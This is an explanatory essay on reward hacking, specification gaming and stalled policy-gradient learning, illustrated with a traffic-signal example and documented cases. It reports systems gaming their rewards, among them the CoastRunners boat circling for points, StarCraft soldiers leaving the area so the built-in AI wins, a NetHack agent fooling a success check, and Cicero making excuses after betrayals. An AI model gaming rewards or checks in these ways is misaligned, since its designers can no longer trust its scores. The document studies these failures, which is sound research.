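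| Ontological | A different quantity for the same concept | Low average speed stands for congestion in place of long average commutes | Mean speed at the junction |
| Scope | A measurement over too small an area or period | The city measures speed only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets | Vehicle speed on a corridor full of pedestrians |

The kinds overlap. One of Pan and colleagues' proxies, for a simulated epidemic response, ignores the political cost of restrictions. They label it ontological, although leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The distinction is still useful because each kind needs a different fix. Changing the weight, for example, could not have fixed the mean-speed reward, which has only one term.

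The type of error in a reward bears on the claim that hacking comes from missing context. Ontological and scope errors replace or leave out something that people care about. A misweighted reward, such as CARLA's, may include everything people care about but get the trade-off wrong.

Sometimes the reward is reasonable and the fault lies in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them told by the researchers involved, and divides the reward-hacking cases into those caused by a flawed reward and those caused by an under-constrained environment. When the reward is flawed, the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but defeats their purpose, and the remedy is a new reward. When the environment is under-constrained, the agent finds a glitch or an omission that lets it skip the challenge, and the remedy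 is a bug fix or an explicit rule.

Suppose the junction's designers switch to the sensible reward, the speed on the slower street. Their simulator deletes any car that has waited ten minutes, and it counts an empty street as flowing freely. The controller can then raise its reward by holding the side street at red until all its cars are deleted. The designers could fix this by repairing the simulator or by subtracting points for every deleted car, so it is hard to say whether the environment or the reward was at fault. Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

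### Failures that look similar

Reward tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and ordinary gaming imprecise, because a reward could penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. For example, a traffic-light controller might learn to end the side street's green just as a lorry rolls onto the detector, so that the lorry hides the queue behind it and the measured speeds improve. This would be hard to classify, because the controller would have disabled a sensor just by switching lights, which is its job.

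In goal misgeneralisation, as Marklund and colleagues describe it, a deployed agent pursues a goal at odds with the one its training objective encoded, even though the reward may have been correct. Suppose a traffic signal controller keeps an ambulance waiting at the head of a short queue while it serves a long one. If the reward had no term for ambulances, the controller still scores well, and the fault is in the reward. If the reward heavily penalised delaying ambulances but none appeared in training, so that the controller simply learned to serve long queues, it does that competently but scores badly on the reward that trained it. The delay looks the same to a bystander in both cases, but scoring the deployed behaviour with the training reward tells them apart.

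Negative side effects are unnecessary harms to things outside the task. Researchers usually address them by penalising an agent for making its surroundings differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. A side effect is also a hack when the harm earns reward. If the path through a vase is one step shorter than the path around it, and the agent loses points for each step, breaking the vase raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If the two paths are equally long, the proxy returns are tied, so the formal definition does not count the breakage as a hack, even though the harm is the same.

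A policy that is merely incompetent scores low on the proxy as well as on the true objective. If the reward is the slower street's speed, a controller that never releases the side street scores zero and has simply failed to learn. Under the mean-speed reward, the same behaviour scores highest of the four policies. The two failures can also occur together. Pan and colleagues mention Atari games in which an agent loops through a sequence that gives a small reward each time. Looping defeats the purpose of the game and scores lower than playing well would, so the agent is both hacking the reward and stuck below the highest score it could get.

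### Move 37

Some unforeseen ways of scoring highly are welcome. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and top players have since adopted ideas from such programs.

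Move 37 was surprising and broke a convention that the reward leaves out, so neither property is enough to make something a hack. DeepMind (2020) distinguishes hacks from desirable new solutions by whether the task specification, which includes the training environment as well as the reward, is correct. The same ingenuity that finds a desirable solution under a correct specification leads to gaming, such as flipping a block over, under a wrong one. DeepMind adds that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

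Under the formal definition, a reward for winning at Go ranks policies the same way people do when all they want is to win. The rule about the third and fourth lines was advice on how to win, and the players dropped it once they saw something better. Taking turns at a junction is different, because drivers want their turn for its own sake. Neither rule is in its reward, so one has to ask people, or know them well, to tell which rule is only advice.

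Some strategies fall between good play and reward hacking. Cicero, an agent that Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, learned not to state false plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who took part in its development, told Dharna and colleagues that it often went silent when it planned to betray someone. Afterwards, he said, it apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, and players often forgave it. Zijlstra says the honesty had a strategic purpose, since liars lose their allies. If that was its only purpose, the silence and the excuse were good play, but if the designers wanted an agent that does not mislead people, both would be hacks.

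People can also disagree about a strategy that raises the score fairly. Diplodocus, Meta's agent for a version of Diplomacy without talking, played Germany as a naval power, which left its western border weak but worked very well on average. Zijlstra suspects that copying this strategy would raise his own average, but he doesn't use it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. His objective includes a dislike of heavy losses that the expected return leaves out.

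The distinction therefore depends on what people intend, and the reward doesn't contain that information, even when it matches what they want, as in Go. The distinction isn't arbitrary, though, because there is a workable test. It asks whether the people responsible, once they understand how the policy earns its score, would change the reward or the environment to stop it. Nobody changed AlphaGo's reward after Move 37, but any city would change the junction's reward after an hour of policy D. The test can be applied only after somebody has seen the behaviour, and the answer depends on whom one asks, since a driver on the main road might be happy with D. It also depends on circumstances, since D is what the city wants on a day when roadworks have closed the side street.

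## Cases of specification gaming and what each one shows

In each of the following cases, a policy earned its score in a way the task's designers did not want. Most of the accounts come from researchers who took part. The cases fall into four groups by what went wrong: the reward measured a substitute for the goal, the agent could collect a reward repeatedly, the simulator had a flaw, or the evaluator saw only part of what happened.

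### A measure standing in for the goal

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produced one, so they added smaller rewards for the earlier stages. In the published version, a step earns 0.125 when the fingers are close to the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 when it sits on the other brick. They used the three-centimetre height as a proxy for grasping, reasoning that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

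While Popov and colleagues were still designing these rewards, they measured the brick's height from the wrong point. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post about such cases, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify that point as the bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raises the bottom face but doesn't require grasping the brick or bring it any closer to being stacked.

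Flipping the brick also earned the arm less reward than stacking it. At 0.25 a step, flipping could earn at most 37.5 over an episode, while a brick stacked early earns more than 100. The arm was hacking the grasping reward but still missing the highest score. Popov and colleagues found two other faults. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it never stacked the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

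NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, is a case where people did much of the specification gaming. A player wins, or "ascends", by descending more than 50 levels, fetching an amulet and climbing back out. This is so rare that a learner rewarded only for ascending learns nothing. In the standard training task of *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), the reward at each step is therefore the increase in the game's own score. Early in the game, that score comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching deeper levels.

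*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a competition that ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score. No entry ascended, so median score decided the ranking. The winner's median was 5,300. A player needs at least 12,200 points to ascend, and human runs that do average 6.98 million. Several entries kept their characters on the top levels, where monsters are weaker. Points earned there brought them no closer to the amulet they needed to ascend. Staying there protected weak characters, which mattered because the competition rotated the starting roles and the median rewards doing tolerably with all of them. It probably also starved many characters, since those that don't explore soon run out of food.

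The three best entries overall used hand-written rules and no learning, so Dharna and colleagues are only partly right that the high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on the early levels. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended rapidly. The best entry in the neural-network category trained only its fighting skill and left exploration to hand-written rules. Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the top levels intentional. The teams knew the aim of the game, but the ranking gave them a reason to stay on those levels. Researchers continue to train on the score, including in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which also reports a separate measure of progress because the score does not always track progress toward winning.

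PAIRED, a training method from 2020, has a less obvious proxy. It is meant to give a policy varied practice by having a program, called the adversary, design tasks for it. A useful task is one that the policy fails although it could be done well, so the designers wanted to reward the adversary for regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return that the policy achieves. Nobody knows the best possible return, so a second agent, the antagonist, stands in for it:

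reward for the adversary = antagonist's return − learner's return

In PAIRED, the antagonist trains to widen the gap between its return and the learner's, while the learner trains to narrow it. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to use PAIRED for robot control, in which the adversary could change the resistance of a joint during the episode. The adversary seemed to apply much stronger forces to the learner while making the task easier for the antagonist.

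The adversary could get a higher reward by treating the two agents differently. Suppose both agents face the same task, and the antagonist scores 80 and the learner 60. The adversary's reward is the gap, 20. If it instead helps the antagonist score 95 and holds the learner down to 5, its reward is 90, but the gap no longer measures what the learner could have done, because the agents did not face the same task. Training in this setting failed, and the researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move through different states, which would have let the adversary distinguish them.

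The best-documented case from physical machinery involves a tokamak, a reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. Martin Riedmiller, who led the work with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center, described it in a podcast interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. The first successful policy held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to use the policy again because they feared the machine would eventually break. The team then removed those coils from the policy's available actions and retrained it successfully.

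The objective measured how well the policy controlled the plasma. Engineers who had worked with the machine for years would have known to spare its coils without being told. Riedmiller reports no damage and gives no figure for the strain. None of the 26 accounts in Dharna and colleagues' collection comes from a service in public use. Companies may have little reason to publish such failures, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that they do not happen.

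### Rewards that an agent can collect again and again

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, but the game does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how a team used the score as an agent's reward, assuming that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. People assume that the point of a racing game is to finish, ahead of the others if possible, whereas the agent was trained only to increase its score.

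OpenAI states that the loop scored higher than completing the course in the normal way could, so the agent was not stuck at a local optimum. Policy D at the junction also scored higher than the wanted behaviour would have.

A bonus for finishing might have helped, but the necessary size depends on the discount factor. Suppose a lagoon brings 3 points immediately and 3 more every 50 steps, for as long as the boat keeps circling. The return from staying is

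3 + 3γ⁵⁰ + 3γ¹⁰⁰ + … = 3 / (1 − γ⁵⁰)

which is about 7.6 with γ = 0.99 and about 61 with γ = 0.999. A boat on the point of finishing would do better to cross the line only if the bonus exceeded that figure. A learner that gives more weight to the distant future needs a much larger bonus, because it counts more of the circles still to come.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, a separate policy controls each soldier in an army. The designers rewarded the policies for reducing the enemy's hit points or shield points. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the policies repeatedly let enemy units recover their shields and then attacked them, when they could have killed them.

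The reward had no deduction for recovery. Killing an enemy unit with 50 shield points and 100 hit points outright would earn 150, while letting its shield recover fully four times first would earn 350. Players value damage because it removes an enemy from the battle, so damage that the enemy recovers from achieves nothing. Samvelyan's account includes no scores.

Both of these reward functions would have worked if each item had given a reward only once. Dharna and colleagues observe that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon, so designers cannot judge a reward function without studying the environment in which it is used.

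### Flaws in the simulator

Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalls a failure in the same StarCraft battles during early experiments without the extra reward for damage. The soldiers learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over, and it was good enough to win. The rewards were rising, and the team believed that its policies were learning to win skirmishes until they looked at the behaviour.

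The reward was reasonable, since the team did want victories, but it didn't specify who had to win them, which people usually take for granted. The researchers fixed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in. Other simulators have had flaws in their physics. In an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues also describe, the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the software let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

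Krakovna and colleagues argue that cases like these are relevant even to equipment in the real world, which has no simulator to exploit, because the underlying problem is a false assumption and false assumptions occur everywhere. They give the hypothetical example of a system that optimises real traffic, whose designers assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. This is an argument by analogy, but the StarCraft battles give it some support, since their designers had not thought about the built-in player either.

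### Evaluators with a partial view

One standard NetHack task is to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with this task's reward and an additional reward, learned from a language model, for what looked like progress in the game. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more often than earlier methods, which often failed to reach the Oracle at all.

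When the researchers examined the agent's play, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted a monster called the yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which in NetHack causes hallucinations. A hallucinating character sees every monster on the screen change into a random other one at each step, and sooner or later one of them looked like the Oracle. The success check only tested for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it recorded a success even though the agent had not reached the real Oracle. The 40% success rate came from the same faulty check as the reward, so it could not reveal the problem.

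Human evaluators can also have a partial view. A simulated grasping robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object.

The same weakness appeared in physical hardware in an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), although they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, instead of a learned policy. The algorithm set the switches on a circuit board holding components such as transistors, with the aim of producing an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. The score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency of 25 kHz and a steady rhythm. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which an oscillator normally needs to keep time, to force an unusual solution.

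One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio that used its tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring procedure sampled the output for two milliseconds, enough for 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the amplified signal looked steady over that short time. An engineer would expect an oscillator to generate its own signal and to keep working when nearby computers are switched off.

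### How much selected anecdotes can establish

A list of failures is poor evidence of how often training fails, because the compilers chose the cases for being failures. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by April 2020, from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and approached some researchers whose stories they had already heard. Neither collection includes a count of the projects in which nothing odd happened, so neither can be used to calculate a failure rate. Sixty cases would be a rate of 6% among 1,000 trained systems, but 0.006% among a million.

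The selection also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. A burning boat is hard to miss on video, but a signal controller that makes a side street wait two seconds too long each cycle may run for years without complaints. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than it appears from the lists.

The quality of the individual accounts varies, too:

| Case | Where the account comes from | Figure for the unwanted behaviour |
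|---|---|---|
| Block flipping | A clause in Popov and colleagues' paper, with a video | None |
| NetHack camping | The organisers' report by Hambro and colleagues | Median score of 5,300 for the winner |
| PAIRED collusion | An account in Dharna and colleagues' collection | None |
| Tokamak coils | A podcast interview | Stable plasma for two seconds |
| CoastRunners | A post by OpenAI | About 20% above human players |
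| StarCraft, shields and lost control | Recollections sent to Dharna and colleagues | None |
| Imaginary Oracle | An account in Dharna and colleagues' collection | 40% recorded success |
| Evolved radio | The researchers' own paper | Nearly perfect score |

No row gives the number of training runs that went wrong. Popov and colleagues usually trained ten agents for each version of an experiment, so they could have counted the agents that flipped the brick, but their paper doesn't include a count. OpenAI's 20% is an average, and OpenAI doesn't state how many games it covers or how many people the agent was compared with.

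Details also change in retelling. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, which suggests that the researchers added it to guide the boat, but OpenAI used the game's own score. Dharna and colleagues write that the StarCraft policies ran out of bounds after the designers had fixed the shield problem, but Foerster says this happened in the first experiments. Neither slip casts doubt on the behaviour, but each affects what one would conclude about its cause. The lists also overlap. Both include CoastRunners, so adding up their totals would count some cases twice.

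The CoastRunners case alone refutes the claim that a policy with a rising average return must be getting better at the task. The tokamak case shows that the problem also occurs outside software. The failures don't depend on one training algorithm, because Popov and colleagues trained the arm with a relative of Q-learning and the radio came from an evolutionary search. They don't require careless designers either, since most of them were specialists working on problems they knew well.

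In the StarCraft battles, the Oracle task and the radio experiment, the score indicated success, and the researchers discovered the fault only when they watched the policy or connected another instrument. The repairs that the accounts describe were often small, such as correcting a boundary or removing a few coils. Dharna and colleagues advise developers to distrust new objectives even after extensive testing.

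The evidence is weaker that hacking arises because the reward omits the social and technical setting. The tokamak fits that explanation best, because the engineers who looked after the machine had the knowledge that the reward left out. CoastRunners fits fairly well, since finishing first is a convention that people bring to any race. The flipped brick and the recovering shields look more like measurement errors, which a designer could have corrected without knowing about norms or institutions. In the NetHack competition, the teams had all the context they needed. But most of these cases come from games, which contain few laws, bystanders or conflicting interests, so the collection could hardly show what happens when a reward leaves those out.

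Estimating a failure rate requires choosing the tasks in advance and reporting every result. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how language models behave in eight settings, whereas the lists collect anecdotes. For control policies, Knox and colleagues' review of driving rewards is closer to a sample than the lists are, because it included published reward functions whether or not anything had gone wrong. But it mainly assessed the rewards, not the policies trained on them, so it gives no failure rate either.

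## Local optima and stalled learning

The robot arm that flipped its brick would have earned more by stacking it, so it had also stopped short of the highest score on its own reward. A learner can stop short in this way for three reasons:

- At a *local optimum*, no small change improves the policy, although a distant policy scores higher on the same reward.
- On a *plateau*, small changes do improve the policy, but so slowly that training appears to have stopped.
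- In a *failure of exploration*, the learner's own trials contain the better behaviour so rarely, or never, that the recorded rewards give no sign of it.

All three produce the same flat curve of average return, and people often call all of them local optima.

### Two changes at once

Policy B at the junction scored 36.2 and policy C scored 41.0. Suppose the controller's plan has two settings, how often the side street gets a green light and how long the green lasts. Under B the side street gets 20 seconds every four minutes, and under C it gets 10 seconds every two minutes. The speeds for the two plans in between are invented, like the others.

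| Side street's green | Main road (km/h) | Side street (km/h) | Mean over all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds every 4 minutes (B) | 38 | 20 | 36.2 |
| 10 seconds every 4 minutes | 39 | 6 | 35.7 |
| 20 seconds every 2 minutes | 31 | 33 | 31.2 |
| 10 seconds every 2 minutes (C) | 42 | 32 | 41.0 |

About seven cars arrive on the side street in four minutes, and ten seconds of green lets out about four. If the controller only shortens the green, the queue grows with every cycle. If it only shortens the interval between greens, the main road has a red light twice as much of the time. If it makes both changes, about three cars arrive between greens, and ten seconds is enough to let them out.

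Suppose the controller makes the two choices independently, each with a probability that training adjusts. If it starts close to B and tries each change 10% of the time, it makes both together only 1% of the time. The mean speed is then about 35.8, lower than under B, so training leads the controller back to B, which is a true local optimum for this controller.

Now suppose the controller has a separate probability for each of the four plans. Moving one percentage point from B to C raises the mean speed by 0.048 km/h, so a small change improves the policy and B is no longer a local optimum. The junction and the reward are the same in both cases, so whether B is a local optimum depends here on how the designers built the policy.

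### Trials that carry no information

Mountain Car, a standard test problem from 1990, shows a failure of exploration. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first drive up the opposite hill and gain speed on the way down. At every step, the policy receives the car's position and velocity and chooses to drive left, drive right or leave the engine off. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

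If each step gives a reward of −1 and trials are limited to 200 steps, every failed trial has an undiscounted return of −200, whether the car stood still or nearly reached the goal. After any action in a failed trial, the remaining return is minus the number of steps left, which is also the baseline. The policy-gradient formula multiplies each adjustment by the difference between the remaining return and the baseline. That difference is zero, so the policy doesn't improve until a trial happens to succeed.

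Q-learning can do better here. If its estimates start at zero, every step lowers the estimate for the action just taken, so untried actions have higher estimates and the car keeps trying them. Designers could also reward the car for being near the goal, although this can trap it partway up the right-hand slope.

### Why training favours what is already likely

Even when the trials do include the best behaviour, policy-gradient training can neglect it. The usual way to turn a network's output into probabilities is the softmax function, which gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In the simplest setting, the learner faces one situation, picks one option and receives its reward at once. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the rate at which training then changes an option's score:

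drive of option a = π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

The difference in brackets is the option's advantage. Suppose there are three options with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and the policy currently picks them with probabilities 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.0144 |
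| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.372 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −1 | −0.56 | −0.386 |

The best option has the largest advantage, but training pushes the policy toward the mediocre option about 26 times as strongly because the policy picks it 30 times as often. Most of the probability therefore moves to the mediocre option.

The best option doesn't catch up quickly after that. Suppose the policy has come to pick the mediocre option with probability 0.998 and each of the others with probability 0.001. The average reward is now 0.7984, slightly below 0.8, because the policy still occasionally picks the bad option. The mediocre option therefore still counts as better than average, and its drive is 0.0016, against 0.0002 for the best option. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. Near such a point, the best option gains on the mediocre one only if

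π(best) / π(bad) ≥ (r(mediocre) − r(bad)) / (2 × (r(best) − r(mediocre)))

With these rewards, the best option must be at least 4.5 times as likely as the bad one. This threshold rises as the mediocre reward approaches the best one, so an option almost as good as the best holds the learner longer than a poor one. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this effect a gravity well and notes that the best option's probability may even fall.

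Mei and Osband ran the calculation for three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The policy first moved towards the option worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

### How long a mediocre option can hold a learner

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Their theorem compares two training runs that start from the same policy, one on the true reward and one on a false reward that differs only in giving the mediocre option the lowest score. For any time T, the run on the true reward takes at least T longer to get close to the best possible reward if the best option's initial probability is small enough.

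The theorem assumes a single situation, exact gradients (computed from all the options rather than from a sample of trials) and very small updates. It also assumes a linear softmax policy, in which an option's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. Finally, it requires the features of different options to have nothing in common.

The detailed version narrows the result by adding conditions on the starting policy. The bad options can have a combined probability of at most 10%, and the best option little more than 1%, so the policy must already pick the mediocre option almost nine times in ten. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best option must start with a probability below about one in a million. The delay is also smaller in relative terms than "arbitrarily long" suggests. If p is the best option's initial probability, the guaranteed minimum time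 on the true reward grows like p^(−14/13), and the maximum time on the false reward grows like 1/p. The ratio of these bounds grows only tenfold when p shrinks by a factor of ten trillion.

Simulations by Shang and colleagues suggest that stalling is more common than the theorem guarantees. The researchers used five options, again with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and started the mediocre option at 50% and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. On the true reward, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre option and stagnated there, longer when the best option started lower. This fits the drive formula, which gives the mediocre option 8 times the best option's initial drive in the 5% case and 2.5 times in the 15% case. On the false reward, the policy moved straight to the best option. The pattern was similar when the researchers estimated gradients from samples.

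An error in the reward can therefore speed up learning. An error can also slow learning, even without reward hacking, if it gives a middling reward to a bad option that the policy often picks. Shang and colleagues find that other errors are harmless, such as a wrong reward for an option that the policy almost never picks.

In a neural network, options do share features, so changing one option's score also changes the others. Each option's score changes by its own drive plus each other option's drive multiplied by the similarity between their features. In the three-option example, suppose the similarity between the best and the mediocre option is −0.1 and all features have length 1. The best option's score then changes by 0.0144 − 0.0372 = −0.0228, so training lowers it. With a similarity of +0.1, the score rises by 0.0516, more than three times the 0.0144 it rises without shared features.

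Shang and colleagues prove that negative similarity can keep the policy's reward below the mediocre option's forever, even though some setting of the weights would pick the best option almost every time. Strong positive similarity reverses the advice about false rewards, because learning to choose the mediocre option then also makes the learner more likely to choose the best one. Giving the mediocre option a low reward can therefore stop the learner from ever reaching the best option.

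### Partial credit

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on small language models, where designers must often decide whether to reward a partly correct answer. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts, for example that the answer must start with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with two different rewards. Partial credit gave an answer 0.5 for each instruction it followed, while all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

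When the untrained model followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model followed both instructions about equally often at the start, both kinds of reward tended to work well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, behaved similarly.

All-or-nothing reward, however, taught the model both instructions in only about half of the runs in the main setting, where the instructions were unequal. In the rest, the model learned neither, because it too rarely produced a fully correct answer to learn from. The designers had to choose between a reward that could leave the model stuck at a mediocre answer and one that could give it no signal, as in Mountain Car.

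Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of instructions and reported those that showed representative behaviour, so the experiment doesn't indicate how often partial credit causes stalling. For some pairs with very unequal starting probabilities, the model learned both instructions quickly under partial credit, so the starting probability is only one of the factors.

Reward models are reward functions that developers train on human or machine judgements and usually rate by ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true objective. For one language model, training with a reward model that had 82.8% accuracy lowered the score from this stand-in by 1.9, while training with one that had 77.8% accuracy raised it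 by 0.4.

Shang and colleagues then changed the measure so that it ignores a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the language model's current average, since training does not usually reinforce such answers. The new measure generally predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Most of what makes a reward model good for training a language model therefore remains unexplained.

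### Plateaus that look like local optima

Theorists have a strong objection to calling these cases local optima. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, cites a proof by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients and small enough steps converges to the optimal policy from any starting policy. The proof covers policies with a separate score for every action in every state.

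The reason is easiest to see with one situation and a single best option. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the size of the gradient is at least

π(best) × (r(best) − average reward)

A softmax policy never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, so this product stays positive until the policy is optimal. When the policy picked the mediocre option with probability 0.998, the bound was about 0.0002. The slope there is tiny but nonzero, so the policy is on a plateau.

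The guarantee is of little practical use if convergence takes too long. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) puts the remaining shortfall after t updates at a constant divided by t, and warns that the constant can be poor. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task on which the method needs at least

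(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). The policy starts by picking all actions equally often, training starts equally often from every state, the gradients are exact, and no state has more than three actions, so neither bad luck nor a bad start explains the delay.

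In the task that Li and colleagues built, the important states form a chain, and learning what to do in one state takes roughly the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places further on takes about 32,000, the state four places on 5.6 million and the state six places on 13 billion. They designed the task to be as hard as possible, so ordinary tasks may be far easier. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that, also in the worst case, a plateau can last for a number of updates proportional to the number of available actions.

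So many reported local optima are probably plateaus, which a learner would eventually leave with enough training. True local optima remain possible when the policy cannot adjust each choice separately. For example, the junction controller that sets interval and green time independently can be permanently blocked from the best option, and the negative similarity studied by Shang and colleagues has the same effect. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks with shared parameters, which make up nearly all modern control policies, or learners that estimate gradients from samples. If an option has a probability of one in a million, the learner is in theory on a gentle slope toward it, but it will probably never try that option in 10,000 trials.

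### Helping the learner search

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. It stops the learner from settling on one option too early, but it also changes which policy is optimal. In the three-option example, with a bonus weight of 0.1, the optimal policy picks the best option 88% of the time and the mediocre one 12%, however long training lasts. Mei and Osband describe this trade-off as faster convergence to a biased optimum. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues (2019), more random policies made the optimisation problem smoother and allowed larger steps, but only in some environments.

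Changing the update rule avoids that bias. Natural policy gradient, on which PPO is based, in effect removes the probability from the drive. The best option's drive is then 1.44 and the mediocre option's 1.24, so the best one grows fastest. According to Li and colleagues, the number of updates natural policy gradient needs does not grow with the number of states. Mei and Osband give little or no weight to options with a below-average reward, so the bad option no longer helps the mediocre one grow. Their policy escaped much faster from the start where the ordinary method had needed 7,000 updates. Their method gets stuck in a case they constructed with shared parameters, but it beat the ordinary one at training a neural network to classify handwritten digits.

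These methods reweight what the learner has tried, which doesn't help if it has never tried a behaviour that works. Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in 2011 with an evolutionary algorithm that steered a simulated robot through a maze with misleading dead ends. Selecting robots that ended up closest to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and selecting for novelty solved it in 39. The maze was small and enclosed, so a search that kept ending in new places would eventually reach the goal. A large open environment has far more new places that don't lead to the goal.

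A curriculum starts with an easier version of the task and makes it harder as the learner improves. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues that applied this idea to partial credit. When the initial model almost never produced a fully correct answer, training with partial credit before switching to all-or-nothing reward worked better than using all-or-nothing reward throughout. Partial credit gives the model a signal to learn from early on, and the switch removes the reward for staying at a half-correct answer.

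Demonstrations show the learner where the high scores are. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI used a single recording of a person playing to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards come only after long sequences of correct moves. They started the agent near the end of the recording and moved the starting point back whenever the agent matched the person's score from there. The agent eventually scored 74,500, more than the person had. The demonstration solved the search problem, but the better search also led the agent to use an emulator bug, not seen in the recording, that made a key reappear.

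### How far missing context explains stalling

All of these stalls can happen even when the reward leaves nothing out. Mountain Car's reward measures exactly what the designers want, which is to reach the goal quickly. Shang and colleagues' learner stalls while training on the true objective, and partial credit covers both instructions the model is supposed to follow.

A reward that neglects part of the task can create a local optimum. At the junction, the mean-speed reward gives little weight to the side street, so shortening only the interval lowers the score from 36.2 to 31.2. If the reward were the speed on the slower street, the same change would raise it from 20 to 31, and shortening the green afterwards would raise it to 32. With that reward, a learner that changes one setting at a time could get from B to C. Making a reward more complete can also create a local optimum. The study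 of driving rewards noted that with a realistic penalty for crashes, a learner early in training may learn never to move.

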